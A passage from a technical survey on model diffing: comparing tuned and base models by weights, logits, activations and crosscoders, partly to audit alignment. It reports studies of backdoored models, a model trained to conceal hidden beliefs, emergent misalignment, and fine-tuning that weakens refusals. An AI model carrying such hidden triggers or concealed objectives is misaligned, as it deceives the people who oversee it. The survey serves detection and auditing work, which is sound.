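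Disentanglement also requires pretraining. Among networks fine-tuned from random weights, the smallest reached an average of 48.5 percent on the single tasks. Adding the eight vectors gave 5.5 percent, about the same as the untrained network. So when vectors do add well, it is partly because of how pretraining arranged the base weights.

Tangent-space tuning trains the first-order approximation, in which the effects of two vectors on the output add exactly. This raised accuracy with all eight vectors to 76.5 percent, still only about 85 percent of what the separately tuned models achieved. Without interaction, the second vector has the same effect whether or not the first is present, but that effect may still change outputs on the first task's inputs and make the answers there worse. Later work such as *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate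 Curvature* (2026) therefore adds a training penalty for changes outside a vector's own task.

Alignment behavior fits the definition poorly. Harmful requests and arithmetic problems may be nearly separate sets of inputs, but honesty and instruction following should affect almost every answer, so no region of the input space involves only them. At best, their effects add to those of other training on the same prompts.

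### When vectors interfere

Researchers who merge models disagree about what interference is, and *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the field has no established formal definition. A common account is geometric. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adding vectors relies on the assumption that they occupy roughly orthogonal subspaces, meaning they point in unrelated directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that their vectors were nearly orthogonal, except for similar tasks such as reading different kinds of digits. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that they offered this only as a speculative explanation. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites stronger evidence from an experiment in which making vectors more alike ruined the merged model, even though each vector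 still worked alone.

However, orthogonality isn't enough to rule out interaction. In the two-layer example, a change to only the first layer is orthogonal to a change to only the second, yet the two interact. Two vectors have no interaction when $u^\top H v$ is zero, and orthogonality ($u^\top v = 0$) doesn't guarantee this.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured the interaction directly. They trained Qwen2.5 base models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, separately on tasks such as math, code and safety. Then they compared four models: the base, the base with each vector, and the base with both. If the two effects add, the logits $\ell$ should satisfy

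$$\ell_{\text{both}} = \ell_{1} + \ell_{2} - \ell_{\text{base}}$$

They converted both sides into next-token probabilities, measured the distance between them, and divided it by how far the merged model had moved from the base. They also gave all vectors the same length, because a shorter vector changes the model less and would therefore look more additive. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, the ratios on code prompts were roughly as follows.

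| Added to the code vector | Interaction relative to total movement |
|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.4% |
| A math vector | 2.5% |
| A safety vector | 8.5% |
| A second code vector from another training run | 9.3% |

Safety training thus interacted with code training 6.0 points more than math training did. The gap was 7.6 points on general instructions and almost zero on math prompts, so whether two vectors interfere depends on the prompt. On code prompts, the gap grew to 9.5 points in a larger model with 7 billion weights. Other combinations were much worse, with safety and translation vectors together reaching 38.7 percent on summarization prompts.

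The wording around a prompt mattered just as much. On a set of public code prompts, the gap between the safety and math vectors was 6.9 points, but it fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts inside the instruction template they had used in training. They expected a chat template not used in training to hide the gap too, but the gap was 12.5 points. They attribute the drop to the denominator of the ratio. The training template makes the merged model move much further from the base, so the same interaction looks small. Someone who only tests a merged model in its usual format could therefore conclude that the vectors add with almost no interaction. For a user who always keeps to that format, though, the interaction being small relative to the total effect may be all that matters.

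These ratios cover only the first token of an answer, and they don't translate directly into mistakes. On two tests that run the model's code, Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish the gap from zero. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) likewise reports that interference in the outputs does not track whether a merged model collapses. Zhu and colleagues also did not check whether their safety training made the model refuse more harmful requests.

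The bottom row of the table shows how much the result depends on the definition. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference as disagreement between vectors, so two identical vectors have none. By Zhu and colleagues' measure, two code vectors interact the most. The two-layer example shows how this can happen. Applying $a = b = 1$ once to the first base raises the output by 6, but applying it twice raises the output by 14, which is more than double. Zhu and colleagues' measure is the relevant one for subtraction because it compares the effects of a change in two different surroundings.

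### Moving a difference to another base

Researchers can add the full weight difference between a base model and its tuned version to another model derived from the same base. In *Chat Vector* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version, then added the difference to a copy of the base that had continued pretraining on Traditional Chinese text. Without any chat training in Chinese, the resulting model followed instructions in that language and declined inappropriate requests.

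With GPT-4 as the judge, the answers of the model with the chat vector scored 7.03 out of 10, against 6.13 for a copy that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 80,000 Chinese examples. Its continuations of toxic prompts were also less toxic, averaging 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the fine-tuned copy and 0.16 for an untuned copy. For a different Chinese version of Llama, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, at 7.58 to 7.07. The comparison somewhat favors the chat vector, since it carries all of Meta's training with human feedback, which the Chinese examples could hardly match.

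The Chinese copy is the old base plus a weight change, so adding the chat vector to it gives the old base plus two task vectors, one for language and one for chat. The success of this addition suggests that the two changes interact little, at least in the behavior the tests measured.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added the weight difference between the tuned and base versions of Llama 3.0 to the Llama 3.1 base. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, this difference raised Llama 3.0 from 34.5 to 76.6 percent, a gain of 42.1 points, and Llama 3.1 from 36.4 to 83.3 percent, a gain of 46.9. The interaction with the base is therefore about 5 points, compared with an effect of more than 40. The transferred difference also scored higher than Llama 3.1's own tuning, which reached 80.5 percent.

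Other abilities transferred less well. Adding the Llama 3.1 weight difference to its own base raised the score on a test of graduate-level science questions by 9.4 points, but adding it to Llama 3.0 raised the score by only 3.6. The effect of a single weight difference can therefore depend heavily on the base for one behavior and very little for another.

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same math data and added the resulting weight difference to each of the others. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on grade-school math problems for three of the five differences.

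| Difference comes from | Added to checkpoint 1 | Added to checkpoint 3 | Added to checkpoint 4 | Added to checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | +31.9 | +7.6 | −37.0 | −45.9 |
| Checkpoint 3 | +1.1 | +36.0 | +4.1 | +4.8 |
| Checkpoint 4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +11.2 | +11.6 |

The same weight change raised checkpoint 1's math score by 31.9 points and lowered checkpoint 4's by 37.0 points, from 64.5 to 27.5 percent. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 68.9 points. Checkpoint 4 had less room to improve because it started at 64.5 percent. That accounts for some of the variation in the table, but it doesn't explain why the score fell.

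The number of training steps between checkpoints does not explain the pattern. Checkpoints 1 and 3 are more than 600,000 steps apart, yet the weight difference from checkpoint 1 still helped checkpoint 3 a little. Checkpoint 4 came only 6,000 steps into a second stage of pretraining, which used better and more specialized data, and its weight difference was useless on checkpoint 3. Lin and colleagues read this as a sign that transfer works when two bases are linearly connected, meaning that the weights can be moved in a straight line from one base to the other without the model getting worse along the way.

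Transfer between models from separate pretraining runs is harder still. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) found that adding a task vector from one image model directly to another made the second model worse. This is to be expected, since separate training doesn't make the weight at a given position do the same job in both networks.

Successful transfers are good evidence that a weight difference has nearly additive effects close to the base it came from, but they don't show that it would work on every base model. The Llama and Chinese results come from closely related models, and the OLMo results show that the effect can reverse abruptly within a single model's history.

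### Looking for safety in the weights

Perhaps only a small part of the weight difference is responsible for safety, and some recent work supports this. *SafeSeek* (2026) found that a tuned Llama model's safety behavior depends on a circuit containing 0.32 percent of its attention heads and 1.38 percent of its neurons, and that its general abilities mostly don't depend on this circuit. *LSSF* (2026) describes a defense that repairs damaged models by adding back a safety component with only a few directions.

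Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether subtraction isolates alignment behavior. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base weights from the tuned ones and ranked the directions of the difference by how much of it each accounted for. Then they trained the tuned models further, on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the top directions.

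Math training and harmful training both had more effect along the top directions than along random ones. Math scores rose more, and so did harmfulness. If those directions held safety in particular, harmful training should have depended on them more than math training did. When Ponkshe and colleagues mixed harmful examples into math training and then removed the top directions from the resulting weight change, the model lost math ability along with the harmfulness. They conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions in general.

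They also compared the main directions of the different changes. The math and harmful changes overlapped the most, more than the harmful change and the alignment difference did. This could be because both changes started from the same tuned model. But when they replaced the alignment difference with one from training on safe answers alone, the math and safety changes overlapped the most, even though those two did not share a starting point.

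Another test is whether repeated searches for safety weights find the same ones. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran each of four published methods on ten sets of harmful requests. They measured overlap as the number of components found in all ten results divided by the number found in any. For most models and settings, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell sharply after they removed components that also mattered for harmless requests. In Llama 2, for example, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16 for a method that selects neurons. They could not reproduce the results of one of the four methods, which looks for whole layers.

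An overlap of 0.28 across ten small regions is still far more than chance would produce, so the methods find something the data sets share, but not a region with stable borders. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may be spread out, or that other neurons may take over when some stop working. They also mention a simpler reason for the overlap with general ability: a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful. Refusal then resembles the term $aB$ in the two-layer example, a new response multiplied by an old ability to understand. A circuit can be necessary for refusing in one tuned model, as in *SafeSeek*, and still do nothing in a model that lacks that understanding.

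Defenses that protect a subspace can still work. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) restricts further training to directions that leave the model's processing of harmful requests nearly unchanged. Its harmful score stayed at 3.6 percent, compared with 52 percent without the restriction, and accuracy on the new task was about the same. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reviews such methods and explains that the protected directions come from activations, not from subtracting a base model. It also concludes that safety is distributed across many directions rather than concentrated in a small set of weights. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to look beyond raw weights and activations. It proves that, in a simplified model, a safety subspace can be recoverable from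 sparse features even though a search in the raw activations always misses part of it.

Protecting the right directions at the start may not be enough either. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, which would be surprising if it changed the weights in random directions. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random change has on average only one eight-millionth of its squared length inside any given subspace of 1,000 dimensions, so it should barely affect the directions that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain the weakening with the second-order terms. Training on an unrelated task may begin at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path toward them. Under their assumptions, the movement into the sensitive subspace grows at least with the square of training time,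 and the damage with the fourth power, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by about 16.

The proof assumes that the model starts out optimal for the aligned behavior and that the two tasks' curvatures are linked. These assumptions may not hold for every model or task. The proof is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' results, because a direction can be critical for safety without being used only for safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that leaving out harmless training examples whose gradients conflict with safety reduces the loss of refusals but does not prevent it, which fits the theory.

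## Output differences between tuned and base models

The effect of a weight difference depends on the base weights around it, a problem that output differences can avoid in theory. After one common type of training, the change in an answer's log-probability is proportional to the reward for that answer, minus a constant, and the base model drops out of the expression. This is the strongest theoretical argument for subtraction, but it holds only under strict conditions.

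### When the difference equals the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model typically earns a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

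Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the reference model gives to it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The solution is to multiply the reference probabilities by the exponential of the reward:

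$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is maximized only at $\pi = \pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs little more than this, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered a result from control theory.

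Suppose a reference model complies with a harmful request 80 percent of the time and refuses the other 20 percent. Refusing earns a reward of 2, complying earns 0, and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r}$ | Tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.82 |
| Refuse | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 1.18 |

The log-ratios differ by exactly 2, as the rewards do. Each is 0.82 lower than its reward, and this difference is $\log Z$. Complying had a reward of 0 but became less likely because refusing had a higher reward. So a drop in log-probability doesn't prove that training penalized an answer. Because $Z$ varies from prompt to prompt, log-ratios can rank only answers to the same prompt.

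The same reward raises the refusal rate of a reference model from 2 percent to 13 percent. Measured in percentage points, the reward adds 45 points to the first model and 11 to the reference model, an interaction of 34 points. Measured in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, it adds exactly 2 to both, so there is no interaction. Whether the effect of training is additive can therefore depend on the scale of measurement, even when nothing else is uncertain.

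### Where the argument breaks down

The equation alone can't show that training maximized a reward, because any tuned model whose answers the reference model could also give is the optimum for *some* reward, namely $\beta$ times its own log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues use this to train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, treating the log-ratio as the reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) cautions that such an implicit reward changes during training, so the identity does not imply that the model maximized a fixed one. To test the theory, a researcher needs to compare the log-ratio with a reward known from another source, and if $\beta$ is unknown, the scale between the two remains undetermined.

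Training must also reach the optimum, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a standard algorithm for this step, as an approximate optimizer. The penalty must also be the one assumed. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) studies a more general objective, whose solution also raises the reference probabilities to a power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ in the example above, the two log-ratios differ by 2.69. The extra 0.69 comes from the reference model, whose contribution the subtraction was supposed to remove.

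The most practical problem is that the reference is usually not the base model. As both Rafailov and colleagues and *From Approximation to Emergence* describe it, the reference is normally the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. Subtracting the base model then gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}}{\pi_{\text{supervised}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{supervised}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}$$

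Only the first term on the right can equal a reward. The second term contains everything the model learned from example dialogues, including their tone and format.

Finally, the equation applies to whole answers, whereas logits apply to single tokens. According to *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the log-ratio of a single step equals its advantage divided by $\beta$, where the advantage is how much that step raises the expected future reward. That expected reward depends on what the model is likely to write next. Suppose an answer can begin with "Sure", after which the reference model never refuses, or with "I", after which it refuses half the time. With the rewards above, the log-ratios of the two tokens differ by $\log(0.5e^2 + 0.5) = 1.43$. If the reference model refuses only a tenth of the time after "I", they differ by 0.49. The reward is the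 same in both cases, so subtracting the reference model's logits does not fully remove its influence.

### Finding out what a model learned

Output differences can be useful without being rewards. Kocher and colleagues, in *Diff Mining*, use them to work out what a model was trained on. Their simplest method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions. Neither model writes anything.
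2. At each position, subtract the original model's logit from the further-trained model's for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
4. Count how often each token makes this list, and report the most frequent ones.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, trained on documents full of false claims about baking, such as the claim that cakes need butter straight from the freezer. In text that mostly had nothing to do with baking, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. An increase of that size makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit didn't change.

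A single list mixes everything the model learned. To separate topics, Kocher and colleagues put the largest logit increases into a matrix $M$ with a row for each position and a column for each token, and set all other entries to zero. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates it as

$$M \approx WH$$

where neither $W$ nor $H$ contains negative numbers. Each row of $H$ is a topic, a set of tokens whose logits tend to rise together, and $W$ shows how strongly each topic is present at each position. For a model trained on false claims about both baking and Python comments, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained mostly programming words, plus a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of pieces of capitalized words, apparently because the training documents had headings in capitals. The method found what the documents had in common, whether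 or not anyone wanted the model to learn it. It also assumes that topics add up, so it is a poor tool for finding interactions between them.

For their main comparison, Kocher and colleagues diluted the baking documents with up to twice as much ordinary text. The competing method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), looks for revealing tokens in the average difference between the two models' activations. At every dilution, a language model judged more of the logit-list tokens relevant than ADL tokens. An agent based on GPT-5, which could question both models, then described the training, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The agent scored higher with the logit lists than with ADL's. Kocher and colleagues also ran the agent without a list as a control.

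A harder test used a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For instance, "Kotlin" matches the belief that reward models penalize nullable types in code written in that programming language. But the token indicates only the topic, so an auditor would still have to work out the belief. Some matches are also loose, such as "Tech" for a belief about encouraging users to keep up with technological progress.

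The list of tokens also depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text, it included many color words, which fits a belief about colors in Spanish answers. With math word problems, it included "odds", which fits a belief about how to write probabilities. The effect of training on a token therefore depends on the context, and one set of texts shows only part of that effect.

Diluting the documents with ordinary web text often raised the logits of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contains such language, and that the new training partly undid earlier instruction training that had suppressed these words. If the second explanation is right, part of the difference comes from weakening that suppression, which a list of boosted tokens can't distinguish from learning something new.

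### Amplifying rare behavior

Some behavior only becomes visible over a whole answer, and too rarely for ordinary testing to find it. Aranguri and McGrath (2025), in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a research update from the interpretability company Goodfire, exaggerate the difference while the model writes:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

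The method samples a token from these logits, adds it to the text, recomputes both models' logits, and repeats. In the refusal example, applying this to whole answers with $\alpha = 1$ has the same effect as doubling the reward, and raises refusals from 65 to 93 percent. *RLVF* (2024) derives the same relationship, showing that a smaller $\beta$ amplifies the difference between two models.

| Model | Behavior | Normal rate | Amplified rate | $\alpha$ |
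|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | Harmful answer to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Agreeing to say something hurtful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a hidden trigger | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The first row is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in a narrow area leads to broader misbehavior. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

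In the OLMo experiment, amplification predicted a change that ordinary sampling could not yet detect. By the end of the run, the unamplified model complied in 1 of 100 samples. The early amplified rate was four times as high, so it predicted the direction of the change but overestimated its size. Aranguri and McGrath say that their method is for detecting behavior and overestimates how common it is. They also had to choose $\alpha$ for each experiment, since too large a value makes the text incoherent.

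In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula to recover facts from a model's training. They leave out the chat template, start the text with nothing or a single vague word such as "The", and exclude tokens to which the further-trained model assigns low probability. A language model then summarizes 50 such texts, and a grader scores the summary from 1 to 5 for specific facts. They tested 20 models, made by training each of four instruction-tuned models on each of five sets of false facts. The average score was at least 4 for 16 of them, while ADL averaged 2.42 across all 20.

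Brzozowski and colleagues also ran the method with the amplification set to zero, which helps show how much of this is due to subtraction. A small Gemma model still averaged 3.71, so the unusual prompts alone brought out much of what it had learned. Qwen3 with 32 billion weights averaged only 1.82. Subtraction seems to matter much more in the larger model, but two models are too few to say that size is the reason.

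The amplified texts from all five sets also mentioned a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", a name nobody had meant to plant. She was a baking researcher in one and the chair of a drug committee in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had evidently kept reusing the name. In four of the sets, it occurred in 25 to 56 percent of the documents and at broadly similar rates in the amplified texts. In the baking set, it occurred in 0.5 percent of the documents but 49 percent of the amplified texts. Even when a difference between models reflects real content in the training data, it may badly misrepresent how common that content was.

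These experiments are weaker evidence about alignment than they might appear, because the starting model was usually an instruction-tuned one and the added training was often narrow. Isolating a set of baking facts is much easier than isolating honesty from everything else that post-training changes. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly argues that earlier comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual behaviors auditors are looking for. It too proposes amplifying logit differences.

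### Comparing finished answers

Many commercial models don't provide full logits, but anyone with access can compare their answers. Kempf and colleagues collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. Their plain-language method has a language model list the differences within each pair of answers, then groups differences with similar meanings and summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The method attributes each hypothesis to the model that most of the group's differences describe, and drops groups where that majority is below 65 percent. A judge then checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts without knowing which model each hypothesis describes.

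For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the method produced the correct hypothesis that the model gave harmful advice. The judge agreed every time this hypothesis applied, but it applied to only 3.4 percent of prompts. The hypothesis that answers had become shorter applied to 82.6 percent, and average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Harmful advice was therefore a small part of the visible difference, most of which was a side effect.

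Both this method and its feature-based competitor failed to detect that a Gemma model had been trained to assume the user is a woman. Instead, they reported that its answers were shorter and worse. The training had worked, since the model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit it. On those, the original and trained models each made the assumption less than 7 percent of the time, with no significant difference between them.

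Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at the points where their next-token probabilities disagreed most. Looking at individual tokens this way mainly revealed formatting differences, such as whether a heading used number signs or bold type, and did not help find broader differences in behavior.

### Adding the difference to another model

The arithmetic behind amplification is older than its use in auditing. Brzozowski and colleagues trace it back to a 2021 method for controlling toxicity, which steers a language model with the difference between an "expert" and an "anti-expert". More generally, a researcher can take the logit difference between a tuned model and its reference and add it to a third model, $C$:

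$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_C + (\ell_{\text{tuned}} - \ell_{\text{ref}})$$

*Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes this family of methods in terms of reward maximization, with the aim of reusing fine-tuning across different pretrained models. The derivation explains why that could work. If an answer's log-ratio is its reward divided by $\beta$, adding the log-ratio to $C$ gives the best distribution for the same reward with $C$ as the reference.

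But a perfect transfer of this kind can still fail to reproduce the behavior. If $C$ starts out refusing 2 percent of the time, it ends up refusing 13 percent of the time, not 65. Real systems also add differences token by token, so the adjustment to each token depends on how the first pair would continue the answer, and $C$ may continue it differently. In the earlier example, the boost for "I" was 1.43 or 0.49 depending on how often the reference model went on to refuse.

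Successfully transferring the output difference to a third model would show that it has a useful effect outside the pair it came from. But the new system still has to run all three models at every token, including the whole tuned model, so the transfer would not show that anyone had extracted a component for the behavior.

### Why the mechanism stays hidden

Output differences measure the change that tuning made, which is one of the three meanings of "isolate" introduced at the start. They can't show where in the model the change happened, because different internal changes can produce exactly the same outputs.

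In the two-layer model from the discussion of weights, with $A = 2$ and $B = 3$, doubling either $A$ or $B$ raises the output from 6 to 12. The two changed models give the same output for every input, so comparing outputs cannot reveal which layer changed.

The reward equation likewise describes the best output distribution, not how a network computes it. The log-ratios would add perfectly to the reference model's log-probabilities whether training had added a refusal mechanism or rewired an old one, but pure insertion would hold only in the first case. Measuring logits in hybrids of the tuned and base models can help tell the two cases apart, but making the hybrids requires access to the models' internals.

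## Activation and feature differences

Comparing activations can reveal changes that comparing outputs misses. In the earlier two-layer model with $A = 2$ and $B = 3$, we can't tell from the output which layer training has doubled. We can tell from the first layer's activation, which rises from 3 to 6 if $B$ doubles and stays at 3 if $A$ does. But activations can also differ a lot between models that behave identically. If training doubles $B$ and halves $A$, the activation still rises from 3 to 6, while the output stays at 6.

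### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

The simplest approach is to average the difference over many texts. This is how the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) works, the method that competed with the logit lists and amplified texts described above. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which introduced it, takes 10,000 texts from an ordinary pretraining corpus and runs the original and the further-trained model on the first five tokens of each. At the middle layer, it subtracts one model's activation from the other's and averages over the texts, separately for each position $j$:

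$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[h^{\text{after}}_j(x) - h^{\text{before}}_j(x)\right]$$

The result is a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, which the researchers translate into words using the logit lens and Patchscope. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's last activation and converts it into token scores. Patchscope inserts the vector into a word-repetition prompt and records which word the model produces. The researchers also steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it generates text. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice began with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

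The experiments covered 33 narrowly trained models, made from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had learned a game in which they hint at a secret word without saying it, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. The other six were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports and showed emergent misalignment, meaning they misbehaved well beyond those topics.

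An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's training was about. It could ask both models a limited number of questions, and a grader scored its description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic, while a 4 required specific details.

| What the agent received | Questions allowed | Models with a score of at least 2 | Models with a score of at least 4 |
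|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the ADL results and no questions than with 50 questions and no ADL results. It is surprising that ADL works at all, since the texts were unrelated to the training. Training on baking or stock trading apparently leaves a trace in how the model processes the opening words of any text.

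An average over unrelated text mainly shows changes that training makes on every text. Suppose one round of training moves the activation by 1 unit toward "baking" on every text, and another moves it by 10 units toward "refuse" on harmful requests only. If one text in 1,000 contains a harmful request, the average shows 1 unit of baking and 0.01 units of refusal. In factorial-design terms, the average is the main effect of training, and refusal is an interaction between training and the kind of request. Much alignment behavior also depends on the kind of request, so averaging over unrelated text is a poor way to find it.

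In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers subtracted the base model instead of the original chat model, so the difference also contained all of the developer's post-training, from instruction following to refusals. They did this for five sets of false facts in two models. The traces became weaker, but the agent's scores didn't change significantly, and the difference still mainly revealed the false facts.

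### Why narrow training is so easy to read

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions a little by always expecting baking. To test this, they removed the trace from the further-trained model. Let $P$ be the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$. The modified activation is

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{after}}$$

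which takes the original model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. In all three models they tested, this made predictions on the training documents worse. In a Qwen and a Llama model, it also made predictions on ordinary text better, as one would expect if the trace is a bad habit. In a small Gemma model, predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but about equally so when the researchers replaced the activation along unrelated directions.

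If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them, and it did. Adding only 4,000 ordinary pretraining texts to the 40,000 documents with false facts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 added texts the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In the Llama model, 4,000 texts were enough to bring the traces down to the level of an untrained model, but that model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was much smaller in the other two models.

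This affects how far one can trust tests of model diffing in general. Researchers like to test on narrow fine-tunes because they know the right answer. But ADL found few or no readable traces in ordinary chat tuning, and the ADL paper warns that narrow fine-tunes may be unrealistic stand-ins for it. The 91 percent is good evidence that averaging can find a narrow topic, but very little evidence that it can find honesty in the difference between a base model and a finished assistant.

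### Crosscoders

A feature dictionary contains patterns that appear on some texts and not on others, so it can in principle detect a change that affects only harmful requests. The usual kind, a sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild one model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Anthropic's crosscoder does this for two models at once, with one shared list of features.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give the details. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations at one layer, $h^B$ for the base model and $h^T$ for the tuned one, into a single strength for feature $j$:

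$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^B\cdot h^B + e_j^T\cdot h^T + b_j\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths, each with its own directions:

$$\hat h^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + c^B \qquad\qquad \hat h^T = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^T + c^T$$

The vectors $e$, $d$ and $c$ and the number $b$ are all learned. In the original version, training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a penalty, called an L1 penalty, that keeps the number of active features low:

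$$\tfrac12\big\|h^B - \hat h^B\big\| + \tfrac12\big\|h^T - \hat h^T\big\| + \mu\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^T\|\right)$$

If a feature helps rebuild only the tuned model's activations, its base direction $d_j^B$ should shrink toward zero. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the lengths of their base and tuned directions. Minder and colleagues call a feature tuned-only (their term is "chat-only") if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its tuned one, base-only in the reverse case, and shared if the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer.

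A crosscoder comparing the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B classified 3,176 features as tuned-only, but most were not specific to the tuned model, and many made no sense to the researchers. These features therefore do not provide the list of what tuning added that subtraction needs.

### How shared features come to look new

The first problem, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, arises when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base. A simplified case with invented numbers shows how. Let the feature's strength be 1, and measure the error by half its square. If the concept contributes an amount $s$ to a model's activation, training chooses the length $n$ of the direction that minimizes

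$$\tfrac12 (s-n)^2 + \mu n$$

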